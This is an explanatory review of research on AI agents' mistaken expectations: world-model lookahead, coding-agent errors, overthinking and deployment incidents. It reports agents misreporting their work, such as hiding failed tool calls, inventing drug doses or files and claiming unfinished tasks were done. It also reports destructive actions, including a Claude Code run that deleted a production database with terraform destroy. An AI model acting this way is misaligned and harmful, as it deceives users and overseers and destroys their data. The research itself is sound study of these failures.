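In *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran an oracle test on 360 OSWorld tasks in ordinary desktop software. At each step, the agent proposes three actions, and a judge (the same model with a different prompt) picks one. In the oracle condition, the harness copies the virtual machine for each candidate, runs the action in the copy and shows the judge the real resulting screenshots. Each copy can run for up to three steps, but only the first action of the chosen candidate then runs on the main machine.

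The team also gave agents a tutorial for each task. Annotators found 110 of the tutorials online and checked that following them completed the task. Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote the other 250 using web search. The table shows success rates for Qwen3-VL-32B with a 50-step limit.

| What the judge sees | With a tutorial | Without a tutorial |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate actions only | 57.4% | 47.4% |
| Predicted text, one step ahead | 54.0% | 48.2% |
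| Predicted text, two steps ahead | 51.5% | 49.4% |
| Real screenshots, one step ahead | 57.5% | 46.8% |
| Real screenshots, two steps ahead | 57.7% | 50.6% |
| Real screenshots, three steps ahead | 58.0% | – |

The tutorial added 10 points. When the agent already had the tutorial, perfect knowledge of the next three screens added only 0.6 points. Without a tutorial, real screenshots from two steps ahead added 3.2 points, or 4.2 when the agent was limited to 15 steps.

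The predicted text comes from the method in *R-WoM* (Mei et al., 2025), which bases its predictions on retrieved tutorials. The original evaluation included an agent that read the tutorials, but not one that also used them to choose among several candidates. Nguyen and colleagues added that comparison, and their agent did at least as well without the predictions, so R-WoM's benefit probably comes from the tutorials and the choice among candidates. This conclusion depends on their own reconstruction of R-WoM, which reproduced a small gain over a judge without predictions when neither had tutorials. Their version of WebDreamer showed no such gain, scoring 47.0% with one step of lookahead and 47.5% with two.

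Real outcomes still helped in some cases where the tutorial was incomplete. One task was to travel to Neptune in Celestia, a program for exploring space. The tutorial gave three ways to start the trip: pressing G, double-clicking or right-clicking. The agent without future screenshots pressed G, which did nothing useful because the tutorial had left out a necessary click on the main view. It ran out of steps before trying the alternatives. The oracle agent tried all three in copies of the machine, saw that only the right-click worked and finished in four steps.

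Most failures came from misjudging the screenshots. Nguyen and colleagues used Gemini 3.8 Flash to sort 2,116 failed runs from the oracle condition by cause. The most common cause was the agent misjudging whether the task was complete, often ending it too early. The second was the judge failing to recognise which candidate made progress, and sometimes repeatedly choosing an action that had already failed. A more accurate world model would not correct either mistake. Gemini's labels may contain errors.

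The study could have missed a real gain of two or three points, because the 57.4% is an average of three runs with a standard deviation of 3.6 points. On 169 tasks in scientific software, looking three steps ahead raised the success rate from 40.2% to 42.4% for Qwen3-VL-32B and from 48.3% to 49.9% for the newer Qwen3.8-27B. These gains were not statistically significant in tests across tasks.

Predictions may add even less when the judge is trained. In *Beyond Next-Screen Prediction*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used examples of good actions to train a model to rank candidate actions without generating future screens. This raised success on AndroidWorld, a set of tasks in phone apps, by 5.8 to 16.4 points, depending on which model proposed the actions, and it beat lookahead with a world model. The team also found that the measured benefit of lookahead could change when they kept the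 candidates and predictions fixed and changed only how the judge received the predictions. Two studies of equally accurate predictors might therefore reach different conclusions because of their prompts.

### When the agent has to ask

In the experiments above, the agent receives outcomes automatically. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) instead let agents choose whether to use a simulator, an exact copy of the environment where they could try any action before taking it. It tested nine models that can read images on four kinds of task: crossing a grid without falling through ice, finding a location, moving objects with a robot arm, and solving Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle.

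Many models seldom used the simulator. GPT-5 used it at least once in 21% of tasks, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B in 7%. Llama-4-Maverick used it almost every time, but its average success rate fell from 35% to 27%. Six models did worse with the simulator available, one did the same, and GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini improved by one and two points. Requiring the models to simulate before acting lowered the average success rate for every kind of task. The paper also reports usage rates below 1% for some models on questions about images, but the simulator there was a video generator that could be wrong, so ignoring it may have been reasonable.

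The researchers used GPT-4o to help sort the cases in which simulation changed the result. Agents often got stuck in loops, kept replanning without acting or misread the simulator's output. They also tended to test only the action they already favoured instead of comparing several. Success was lower in tasks with more simulator calls, though this could be because agents used the simulator more on harder tasks.

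The rules may also have penalised simulation. As the paper describes the procedure, a simulated action counts towards the same step limit as a real one, so an agent that checks every move would have about half as many real moves. Forced simulation would then look harmful even if the agent understood every result.

### Comparing the designs

True outcomes helped most in Chen and Chen's single decisions, where the scorer received a line of text beside each candidate and only had to detect that one read "Nothing happens". Chae and colleagues' oracle test for WMA had a similar format and also showed a large gain. On OSWorld, the judge had to interpret screenshots and estimate how close each was to a finished task. Qian and colleagues' agents also had to decide when to simulate and what to try. Accurate outcomes seem to help less when the agent has to do more of this work. But the experiments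 also differ in their models and tasks, so nobody has yet isolated this effect.

Most of the models are small or old by current standards. Chen and Chen also ran Qwen-27B with extended reasoning turned off. Reasoning greatly improved GPT-5.6 Sol's predictions of program behaviour, so a prediction made with careful reasoning could add information that a quick scorer lacks, even if the same model does both. Chen and Chen's precondition check tested this possibility only weakly, because it allowed just one short sentence of reasoning.

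Their lookahead also stopped after one step, in a game with fixed rules and short, regular replies. A web page contains far more detail that a model could predict wrongly, and nobody has yet run the full set of placebo notes on a web agent. An impossible action in ALFWorld changes nothing and uses up one step, so a model that often wrongly predicts success can still win. The same error before `mv january.csv archive` would destroy a file, so success rates in a household game are weak evidence of how much a correct prediction would help with shell commands.

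## Recorded runs: what agents wrongly expected and what followed

Wrong expectations can do more damage when agents work on code, databases and terminals than when they play a household game. In logs of this work, the agent has usually not written down what it expected, so researchers infer it from the action and the state of the environment at that moment.

### Five kinds of wrong expectation

The mistakes in these logs fall into five kinds, according to what the agent wrongly expected.

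| What the agent expected | Example | What the agent saw |
|---|---|---|
| A precondition holds | It runs `python reproduce.py`, but nobody has created that script. | An error |
| Something has a certain name or location | It imports `env` from a module that offers only `Env`. | An error |
| An action has its intended effect | It runs Python code to create a set of folders. The code finishes, but the folders are missing. | No error |
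| An action has no other effect | A simulated kitchen robot handles raw bacon, then picks up the bread with unwashed hands. | Normal success |
| The task is finished | It submits a bug fix that leaves the cause of the bug in place. | Its own tests pass |

The first two kinds look alike in a log, but an agent that tries to run a missing script has to write it, whereas an agent that gets a name wrong has to look up the right one.

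*How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (Roig, 2025) describes a run in which Llama 4 Maverick executed code that should have created several nested folders, then found that even the outermost one did not exist. While looking for the cause, it checked the current directory, which was the harness's own folder. It started building there, although the instructions gave a different path, and ran out of turns. Chae and colleagues' web predictor made a similar mistake when it predicted new results from a search box that still contained the old text.

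### Mistakes that raise an error

*StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) has the largest count of wrong expectations in coding logs. It starts with 80,036 runs, published in 2024, in which a model tried to fix bugs in public Python projects using the SWE-agent harness. It keeps at most one failed and one successful run per bug, which leaves 4,398 runs with 120,801 tool calls.

The study counts a call as mistaken if any of its preconditions is false when the agent issues it. Automatic rules first picked out calls that had failed with certain errors or that the harness's editor had rejected. Two researchers then inspected the files as they were before each call and decided whether the call rested on a false assumption. A third settled disagreements. The researchers confirmed 9,595 mistaken calls, about 8% of the total.

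At least one of these calls occurred in 46.6% of failed runs and 32.3% of successful ones. Failed runs averaged 30 calls and successful runs 16, so failed runs had more opportunities for a mistake, and the gap does not show that these calls caused the failures. The rates per call were closer, at 8.2% in failed runs and 6.2% in successful ones.

| What the false assumption concerned | Calls | Runs affected |
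|---|---|---|
| A path given to the editor | 3,469 | 946 |
| Another file, path or working directory | 688 | 249 |
| An import or installed package | 2,346 | 689 |
| A name or function in Python code | 1,677 | 471 |
| The arguments a tool accepts | 1,220 | 101 |
| Which file or lines the editor had open | 191 | 131 |
| A software version | 4 | 1 |

Files and paths account for 43.3% of the calls, and Python names and packages for 41.9%. These categories do not distinguish files missing altogether from files the agent looked for in the wrong place.

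Mistakes about tool arguments were concentrated in a few runs, with about 12 mistakes in each affected run. In one of the paper's examples, an agent issues `search_file "ClassDef" 100 1200` to search lines 100 to 1200. The tool accepts only a search term and a file name, so the harness treats `100` as a file name and rejects the call because no such file exists. The agent is wrong about how the tool works ($\hat{T}$), but the error message is about a missing file, so the agent might check its files instead of the tool's documentation.

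Shan and colleagues also measured how much work agents needed to recover. They followed 1,606 episodes that began with a mistaken call, and counted an agent as recovered once it successfully ran the intended command with the right file, module or name. They left out rejected editor commands because agents rarely tried the same one again. Agents recovered in 1,120 episodes, after a median of 3 steps and 22,400 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). In the other 30.3%, the agent never retried the command, continued for a median of 18 more steps and failed the task. Some of those agents may have given up on something unimportant and failed for another reason.

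Roig's study shows in more detail how agents recover. He read 900 runs by hand, covering three models and ten office-style tasks with files, spreadsheets and databases, with 30 runs for each model on each task. On one task, DeepSeek V3.1 sometimes tried to write a file in a folder that did not exist. It read the error and created the folder, so the mistake wasted only one call, and it completed the task in all 30 runs.

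Granite 4 Small, a much smaller model, had more trouble with names. In one database task, it began by querying the table `orders`, but the real name was `enterprise_orders`. In successful runs, it read the error, listed the tables and looked up the column names. In some failed runs, it found the right table but kept guessing the column names. It completed 13 of 30 runs. With instructions to read the database's structure first, it completed 30 of 30, so missing information probably caused most of the failures.

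An error message does not help if the agent can't interpret it. In another run, Granite left the final brace off a tool call, and the harness replied that the call was not valid JSON, the required format. The model made 19 more attempts and never added the brace.

These errors are probably less important for the best current agents. Shan and colleagues' automatic detector flagged 79 (17%) of 475 newer runs with Qwen3.8-27B, though that figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier ones because the detector misses some mistakes that human annotators would find. *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), which uses a harder set of software tasks, gives similar evidence. It used GPT-5 to sort failed runs by cause. Smaller open models struggled with syntax, formatting and tool use, while Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 more often failed because they could not solve a complex task.

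### Mistakes that raise no error

Shan and colleagues' screening starts from errors, so it misses every mistaken call that runs without one. If an agent ran `mv january.csv archive` and overwrote an old file named `archive`, the call would not be among the 9,595.

Roig found several silent mistakes in database work. In one, Granite filtered orders by the region code "SW" without checking which codes the database used. The query was valid but matched nothing, so it returned 0, which Granite recorded as the answer. DeepSeek V3.1 looked up the region codes first in 27 of 30 runs of a one-question task, and all 30 runs succeeded. When the task had six questions, it succeeded in only 14. In some of the failures, it looked up the status codes after getting a suspicious zero, but not the region codes.

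An implausible result can alert an agent to its mistake. Llama 4 Maverick assumed that a spreadsheet had a column called `age`, but the column was named `AGE_YRS`. Its code tolerated missing columns, so the program ran and gave an average age of 0.0 or a count of zero customers. In 21 of its 22 successful runs on that task, the model read the output file, identified the result as wrong and corrected the column name. On another task, Maverick sometimes counted "Southeast" and "Southwest" as part of "South". The totals were wrong but looked reasonable, so nothing prompted it to check them.

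Lu, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *SIMMER*, built a simulated kitchen to measure mistakes that do not stop a plan. It has 77 actions and 262 objects, and the simulator tracks facts such as whether food is contaminated and whether the stove is on. Six models each wrote complete plans for 100 cooking tasks, without seeing the result of any step. The researchers then ran the plans and recorded three types of failure:

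- An immediate failure violates a precondition, such as chopping lettuce that is still in the fridge.
- A latent failure lets every action run but spoils the result or leaves a hazard.
- An irreversible failure is a latent one that no later action can repair, such as contaminating salad vegetables on a board used for raw chicken.

The table gives the number of plans, out of 100, with at least one failure of each type.

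| Model | Immediate | Latent | Irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74 | 56 | 24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66 | 32 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85 | 29 | 28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99 | 52 | 45 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96 | 48 | 36 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 99 | 46 | 34 |

No model produced more than 17 failure-free plans. In the bacon example, GPT-5.4 planned for the robot to put the bacon in the pan at step 16 and pick up the bread at step 46 without washing its hands in between. The plan also had the robot serve the dish with the stove still on.

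The researchers traced the latent failures to three causes. The most common was failing to track how contamination spreads by contact. Models also skipped steps that recipes leave out because cooks know them, such as washing a dirty egg before cracking it, and steps that remained once the food was ready, such as turning off the oven.

When GPT-5.4 used the ReAct method and received the actual new state after every step, immediate failures fell from 1.75 to 0.06 per plan, but latent failures rose from 1.11 to 1.98. The simulator rejected actions that could not take effect but gave no warning about hazards. Lu and colleagues suggest that the extra actions in revised plans created more chances for mistakes that triggered no warning.

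Predicting outcomes, by contrast, reduced both types. The team told models to predict the effects of each action, check for violated preconditions and hazards, and revise the action if necessary. With this prompt, GPT-5.4's latent failures fell to 0.34 per plan and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 1.06 to 0.30. This is one of the clearer cases of imagined outcomes helping, but not all of the improvement came from the prompt. GPT-5.4 also switched from low to high reasoning effort, and Claude got extended thinking, which it had not used before. The gains were smaller for the models whose settings did not change. The number of plans with latent failures fell from 48 to 35 for DeepSeek and from 46 to 37 for Qwen, but the number of Qwen's plans with irreversible failures rose from 34 to 37.

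The prompt also named many of the hazards that the simulator tests, including unwashed hands and shared cutting boards. When the researchers tested the prompt's parts separately on GPT-5.4, the instruction to track the state cut immediate failures to 0.69 per plan but left latent ones at 1.13. The hazard checks alone cut latent failures to 0.55. GPT-5.4 seemed able to predict these side effects once it knew which ones to look for, but that helps less when nobody has listed the hazards.

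These rates come from a kitchen with strict hygiene rules, so they do not estimate how often coding agents overlook side effects.

### How long mistakes stay hidden

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, measured how long mistakes go unnoticed on Terminal-Bench. They examined 1,184 failed runs by seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, in three harnesses. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels for each run, and two people checked every label against the full log.

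In each run, the annotators marked the error that decided the outcome (median step 7), the point after which the agent never got back on track (median about step 12), and the first visible sign of trouble (median about step 16). In a typical failed run, the agent therefore had about five steps in which it could still have corrected the mistake, but the output showed no sign of trouble during those steps. The study attributes most of the decisive errors to the agent's false beliefs.

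The annotators knew that each run had failed, so these errors may look more obvious in hindsight than they were. "Unrecoverable" here means only that the agent did not recover, and a different agent might have recovered from the same position.

Some mistakes stay hidden until after the agent has finished. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) compared 19 agents on SWE-bench Verified. Twelve issues needed a change of ten lines or fewer in a single file, yet no agent fixed any of them. The best agents found the right file every time. In ten of the twelve cases, they misjudged where in the program the fix belonged or how far it should reach.

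One of these issues concerned Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts. On some screens it doubles a figure's resolution, and saving the figure stores the doubled value. Each time someone saves and reloads the figure, the resolution doubles again, from 200 to 400 to 800. The best agent understood the doubling and edited four files to prevent it. The correct three-line fix leaves the doubling alone and restores the original value before saving.

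The agents' fixes for these issues ran and passed the tests the agents had chosen, so the agents had real observations to support their belief that the work was done. But they had misunderstood the bugs, so their tests did not cover the causes.

### The overthinking study

An agent sometimes reasons about what the environment would do when it could run a command and find out. Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Danger of Overthinking*, call this overthinking. They looked for it in the runs of 19 models on SWE-bench Verified, using the OpenHands harness. The paper's abstract counts 4,018 trajectories and its results section counts 3,908. The team describes three patterns:

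- In analysis paralysis, the agent keeps adding to its plan and makes little progress in the environment.
- In rogue actions, the agent meets an error and then issues several dependent actions at once, without waiting for the result of each. These are unchecked assumptions.
- In premature disengagement, the agent ends the task because it has reasoned that its fix works, or that no fix is possible, and does not check.

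Claude 3.5 Sonnet read each trajectory and scored it from 0 to 10, without knowing whether the fix had worked. A score of 0 to 3 means that the agent always waited for feedback, 4 to 7 that it sometimes relied too much on its own reasoning, and 8 to 10 that it relied on its reasoning completely. Long reasoning does not raise the score if it leads to action. Under the scoring instructions, an agent that keeps applying the same failed fix still gets a 0 if it waits for the result each time.

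To validate the scores, four experts rated 20 randomly chosen trajectories, and their ratings correlated strongly with Claude's. Twenty trajectories are enough to show broad agreement but too few to check it for each pattern or model separately.

Reasoning models scored 3.5 on average, and other models scored 2.2. Models with higher average scores fixed fewer issues. Each additional point was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower among reasoning models and about 16 points lower among the others.

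The team then used the score to choose between attempts. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, fixed 29.1% of issues at high reasoning effort, for \$1,400, and 21.0% at low effort, for \$400. When the team ran the low-effort version twice and kept the attempt with the lower overthinking score, it fixed 27.3%, for \$800. With three attempts it fixed 30.3%, slightly more than the high-effort version, for \$1,200.

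### Does overthinking cause the failures?

The correlation could have other causes. Hard tasks might make an agent reason at length and fail, and weak models might do both on any task. The scoring method also creates some of the correlation, because an agent that gives up without checking scores between 8 and 10 and is unlikely to have fixed the bug.

Task difficulty and differences between models can't explain the selection result, because the competing attempts used the same model on the same issue. Choosing between them at random would give an average success rate of 21.0%, so the score does help identify the better attempt. But it may help mainly because it separates out attempts that ended too early. In that case, the gain would not show that relying on reasoning made the other attempts fail.

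Changing o1's reasoning effort gives a more direct test. More effort did not make o1 rely less on feedback, which does not fit the idea that too much thinking is the problem. At high effort, o1 fixed more issues and had a lower average overthinking score (2.43, compared with 2.77 at low effort). The paper's text describes the low-effort score as 35% higher, but these averages differ by only 14%.

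Changing the interface made a larger difference. When the high-effort version of o1 used OpenAI's built-in format for tool calls, its success rate rose from 29.1% to 47.7% and its overthinking score fell from 2.43 to 1.05. Some of the apparent preference for reasoning may have come from an awkward way of calling tools. The built-in format could also have improved success in other ways, such as by preventing malformed calls.

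Mehtiyev and Assunção show how much task difficulty can distort such comparisons. For each of their 19 agents, failed runs took 14% to 112% more steps than successful ones. But on the 416 issues that only some agents fixed, successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps compared with 39.6 for failed runs. This second result may only reflect that stronger agents take more steps. The study did not measure reasoning, but it found that agents that read more code before their first edit fixed more issues.

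Experiments on newer reasoning models suggest that much of their reasoning is unnecessary but harmless. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used a judge model to mark passages where the agent repeated known information or added padding. Deleting such passages as Kimi K3 worked cut its reasoning by 41% to 46% and left its success largely unchanged on both SWE-bench Verified and MCP-Atlas, a set of general tool-use tasks.

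In a second experiment, the team paused runs partway through, deleted the marked text and let the agent continue. On SWE-bench Verified, the success rate was the same with and without the deletions at all three points they tried. On MCP-Atlas, deleting text after the first turn lowered the success rate from 75.3% to 65.6%. If length alone made agents fail, these cuts should have raised success. The judge did not mark predictions of outcomes separately, so the experiments do not show whether removing those would help.

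*An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* (2025) found that shortening reasoning by 10% to 30% preserved performance on standard programming tasks but clearly reduced it on hard ones.

More reasoning does not reliably correct a wrong expectation. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) gave agents reports of bugs that did not exist, so the right response was to leave the code alone. GPT-5.4 mini did this in 61.5% of cases at low reasoning effort and 65.8% at the highest setting, a difference smaller than the margin of error. Changing the prompt had a larger effect, which suggests that the model needed to be told that making no change was acceptable.

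## When agents report an expected result as a real one

When a tool fails, returns nothing or never runs, some agents report the output they expected as if it were real. This can mislead the user as well as the agent, because a user who reads only the final report cannot tell an invented figure from one the agent looked up.

An invented result is harder to catch than a call to an invented tool, because the harness rejects such calls automatically and no software does the same for false statements in a report.

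### Broken tools and missing files

In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 200 tasks in medicine, finance, law and other fields. They designed each task so that the agent could not complete it as asked, then checked whether the agent told the user. The table gives the percentage of tasks in which each failure occurred, for the lowest, median and highest of the 11 models.

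| Obstacle | What the agent did | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The file-reading tool did not work | Answered without reporting the failure | 27.5 | 67.5 | 97.5 |
| The file did not contain the answer | Answered without saying so | 55.0 | 75.0 | 90.0 |
| The file was unreadable, but one with a similar name was readable | Used the other file without saying so | 2.5 | 57.5 | 90.0 |
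| There was no tool for downloading the file | Did not report the failed download | 30.0 | 72.5 | 97.5 |
| | Invented the file and saved it | 5.0 | 22.5 | 42.5 |
| The file to download did not exist | Did not report the failed download | 0.0 | 62.5 | 82.5 |
| | Invented the file and saved it | 0.0 | 52.5 | 70.0 |

The published rates are consistent with 40 tasks of each type. With that many tasks, a typical rate has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. Small differences between models could therefore be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain the high rates across so many models.

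In one run, the agent had to find a dose of the drug Xarelto. Its log contains "Dose found: None", yet it gave the user a specific dose with a plausible explanation. In the worst cases, the agent wrote an entire document, such as a medical record, saved it under the requested name, and then read and analysed it as if it had downloaded it. The agent really does read a file in these cases, but the content is invented, and a check that the file exists would pass.

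The scoring was lenient in that an agent could guess or invent a file and still count as honest if it disclosed this, even through a hint inside the file. GPT-5 often wrote a substitute file but labelled it as synthetic. The scoring was also strict, because leaving out the failure counted against an agent even if it made no false statement. GPT-5 judged all 11 models, including itself.

GPT-5 reported the problem every time the file to download did not exist, which Guo and colleagues attribute to OpenAI's training against deception. That training did not carry over to tasks where the file existed but the agent had no download tool. In 72.5% of those cases, GPT-5 did not mention the failure. Web search still worked, so GPT-5 may have found the same information elsewhere and left out the failed download because it no longer mattered.

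### How the instructions changed the rates

Undisclosed failures fell sharply when three models were told not to guess or simulate and to report anything unusual promptly, although the paper's abstract describes the effect as "only limited reductions". On the file-reading tasks, the rate fell from 63.8% to 25.0% for DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, from 83.3% to 50.0% for Kimi K2 and from 77.5% to 30.0% for GLM-4.5, which are relative reductions of 40% to 61%. The remaining rates are far too high for medical or financial work.

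Many of the original tasks required an answer in a fixed format, such as one option from a list, which leaves little room to mention a broken tool. Removing that requirement lowered the deception rate by 40 points for DeepSeek, 22.5 for Kimi K2 and 35 for GLM-4.5. Some of what the study counts as deception may be agents following a badly designed instruction. Developers often require fixed formats so that other software can read an agent's answers, and they would be wise to include an option for "could not complete".

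In the download tasks, the agent had a second job to do after saving the file. Without that job, DeepSeek hid the failed download in 70.0% of tasks instead of 90.0%, but GLM-4.5 hardly changed. The share of invented files did not fall for any of the three models. Removing hints about the file's contents had little effect on that share, so the agents did not need a description to copy from.

### False claims in less artificial tasks

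Agents also make false claims when the task is possible. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) tested nine models on 224 office tasks, using working copies of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. It scored each run by comparing the service's database before and after, so an agent could not pass just by claiming to have made a change.

In one task, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to create a Box "hub" called Model Evaluations and add eight files to it. Box had introduced the programming interface for hubs in July 2025, probably too late for the model to have learned about it. The agent tried a different feature, called collections, and received a reply containing only empty values. It then looked up the existing collections and found only Favorites. It still reported in its final summary that it had created the hub, added the eight files and verified the result. When the researchers supplied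 the relevant documentation, the same model created the hub and checked its contents, so missing knowledge explains why the first attempt failed, though not why the agent reported success.

Pysklo and colleagues used a judge model that found at least one hallucination in 36.8% of 3,955 runs. The rate ranged from 12.3% for DeepSeek V3.2 to 61.7% for Llama 4 Scout. The hallucination category combines false claims of completion with invented actions, states, context and capabilities, and the paper gives no separate rate for false claims. The category also misses some false claims. In a calendar task, gpt-oss-120b planned to delete an old calendar, never issued the call, and reported that everything was done, but the paper uses this run as its example of a reasoning failure.

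In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied what agents do after an action appears to have no effect. They saved everything an agent had seen up to a given point, replaced the newest observation with the previous one, and asked various models for the next step. A judge model marked the step as a hallucination if the agent continued as though its last action had worked. The hallucination rate ranged from 20.5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 56.4% for two Llama models.

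In one example, an agent has to send two employees separate messages about their passwords. It tries to switch from Mike Chen's chat to Mark Johnson's, but the click fails, and it sends Mark's password to Mike. The page still shows Mike's chat, so unlike an agent whose tool returns nothing, this one has a real observation but overlooks it.

The team chose moments at which agents tend to go wrong, so these rates do not measure how often such mistakes happen in normal use. The judge agreed with human labels on only about three quarters of a sample of 160, and the models are now old. One comparison suggests that training a model to reason does not necessarily make this failure worse. DeepSeek's reasoning model made the mistake in 36.5% of cases and its ordinary chat model in 45.9%, although neither could process some of the longest examples.

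### Finding the false step

If a report looks wrong, someone has to find the step that caused the error. In *AgentHallu*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether 13 models could do this. They collected 443 runs that ended in a plausible but wrong answer, and people marked the earliest step that, if corrected, would have led to the right answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, finding that step in 41.1% of runs, compared with 8.7% for random guessing.

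Mistakes in using tools were the hardest to locate. In the paper's results, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 19.4% on them, and guessing would score 7.2%. The five proprietary models averaged 11.6%, which the abstract mistakenly gives as the best model's score. The category covers missing, unnecessary, conflicting and wrongly specified calls, so it is only indirect evidence about invented results. A missing call is probably the closest case, and it is hard to spot because a reader has to notice that a step is absent.

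The researchers had made the test harder by removing runs on which four judge models all agreed. The models did better when they read the log one step at a time. GPT-5's score rose from 32.7% to 42.7%, but it used more than three times as many tokens. Longer runs were harder. Even the human annotators initially agreed on the step in only 77.9% of cases.

Human reviewers and judge models also disagree about whether a run contains a hallucination. In *Beyond Final Answers* (Badave, Borse and colleagues, 2026), human reviewers and a judge model assessed 225 runs from a system of agents for industrial maintenance. The reviewers found hallucinations in 68.3% of runs and the judge in 79.1%. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.456, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Procedural errors, which include claiming to have completed a step that is absent from the log,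 made up 38.5% of the failures.

With so much disagreement, any rate of false claims depends heavily on who judges them. Agent-Diff avoids this problem for claims about changes by comparing databases, which shows whether the hub exists. This comparison cannot detect an invented dose in a report, because the agent was not supposed to change anything in that task.

### Newer models

Developers' own tests suggest that recent models invent fewer results. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test with prompts that call for abilities the model does not have. Claude Opus 4.6 avoided hallucinating on 26.0% of them and Mythos Preview on 84.8%. Earlier models often wrote out a tool call and its result, as if a shell or database had run. Mythos Preview instead replied that it lacked the tool and suggested an alternative.

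Summaries of coding work have also become more honest. According to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for those two models gives a rate of 4.6% for dishonest summaries, compared with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A summary can be dishonest without containing an invented tool result, so the rate for invented results alone may be lower.

OpenAI reports that, in a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, its monitoring flagged GPT-6 Astra for serious misaligned behaviour about half as often as it flagged its model Sol. Those flags are not specific to misreported results, so they are little help in estimating how often Astra invents results.

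Because of these improvements, the 2025 rates are a poor guide to the best current models. But the developers' tests differ from Guo and colleagues'. GPT-5's uneven results suggest that a model might report that it has no database tool but still hide a download that failed halfway through a long task.

### Habit, reward or deception

The same false report could come about in at least three ways.

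The agent may be continuing a pattern from its training text, where output normally follows a command and a summary normally follows a request for one. When the output is missing, the model would then write what usually comes next. Zhang and colleagues favour a version of this explanation, in which training on open-ended conversation encourages models to fill gaps. The explanation fits the older Claude models particularly well, since they wrote the call and the result in one go without any tool.

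Training may also have rewarded agents for appearing to succeed. If a grader reads only the final report, an agent that admits failure scores worse than one that invents a convincing answer. Guo and colleagues give a similar explanation, that alignment training puts more weight on looking helpful and complete than on being grounded in evidence. They add that a tool's error is often a short line of text with no instruction about how to respond, so the agent may treat it as a minor glitch.

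Deliberate deception would require the agent to recognise that the result never arrived and to hide this so that the user believes otherwise. The paper calls the behaviour "upward deception", but its definition covers any run in which the report looks successful and the work was not, regardless of intent. Lines such as "Dose found: None" show that the agent's context contained evidence of the failure. The large effect of a simple instruction suggests that agents can often recognise a failure when told to look for one, but neither finding shows that they meant to mislead anyone.

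Three experiments could help separate these explanations. The first would pause a copy of the run just after the report and ask the agent whether the download had worked. If the agent answers "yes", it probably holds a false belief. If it answers "no", it had the information and left it out of the report.

Another test would be to tell some agents that the user will read the full log, and others that the user will read only the report. An agent that deceives strategically should make fewer false claims when the user can catch them, while an agent following a habit should change little. The wording would need care, because any mention of the log might also remind the agent to consult it.

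To test the effect of reward, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same tasks and reward only one of them for admitting failure. They could also test the model before this training, since false reports at that stage would have to come at least partly from something other than the reward. Guo and colleagues' tasks would suit these experiments, but so far the team has varied only the instructions.

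## Incidents in deployed systems

In real use, agents have destroyed files and databases because they were wrong about what a command would do. Most of the evidence comes from the people who lost the data, and their accounts vary in how well they record what the agent expected.

### Gemini CLI and the folder that did not exist

In July 2025, product manager Anuraag Gupta was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the terminal. He asked it to rename the folder it was working in and move the contents into a new sub-folder. The agent correctly replied that it could not rename a folder from inside, and offered to create a new folder and move the files there. It ran `mkdir`, then the move commands. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*, `mkdir` had failed and the agent carried on as if the folder existed.

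The agent expected each file to land in the new folder, but the folder did not exist. When the destination of a move does not exist, the computer normally gives the file that name, so each later move would have replaced the previous file, as in the `archive` example. The database records that the moves overwrote all but one file and that attempts to undo them failed. A listing after `mkdir` would have shown that the folder was missing.

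According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the agent failed to recognise that `mkdir` had not worked. Either the harness returned an error and the agent overlooked it, or the harness returned nothing and the agent assumed the result it expected. In the second case, a clearer message from the harness might have prevented the loss.

### A clean-up that deleted a production system

*How I Dropped Our Production Database*, which Alexey Grigorev published under the name alexeyondata, describes the best-documented case. Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud servers, databases and networks. A state file lists everything Terraform manages, and `terraform destroy` deletes whatever is on that list.

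On 26 February 2026, Grigorev had the agent set up a new website from a new computer. He had left the state file, Terraform's list of his existing systems, on the old computer, so Terraform treated those systems as missing and began to build them again. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the process and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. The agent began deleting them through Amazon's command-line tool.

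Meanwhile, Grigorev copied his old Terraform folder to the new computer so that the agent could compare the two sets of resources. The agent unpacked the folder and, without Grigorev noticing, replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live systems of his course platform, DataTalks.Club. The agent then said it would switch to `terraform destroy`, because Terraform had created the resources and removing them the same way would be "cleaner and simpler".

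That reasoning would probably have been sound before the old state file was in place, but with that file the command deleted the platform's database, network and load balancers, along with the automated snapshots of the database. The platform held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. Amazon's support staff found a snapshot that Grigorev could not see in his console and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One recovered table had 1,943,200 rows. The lasting cost was a support plan that added about 10% to his cloud bill.

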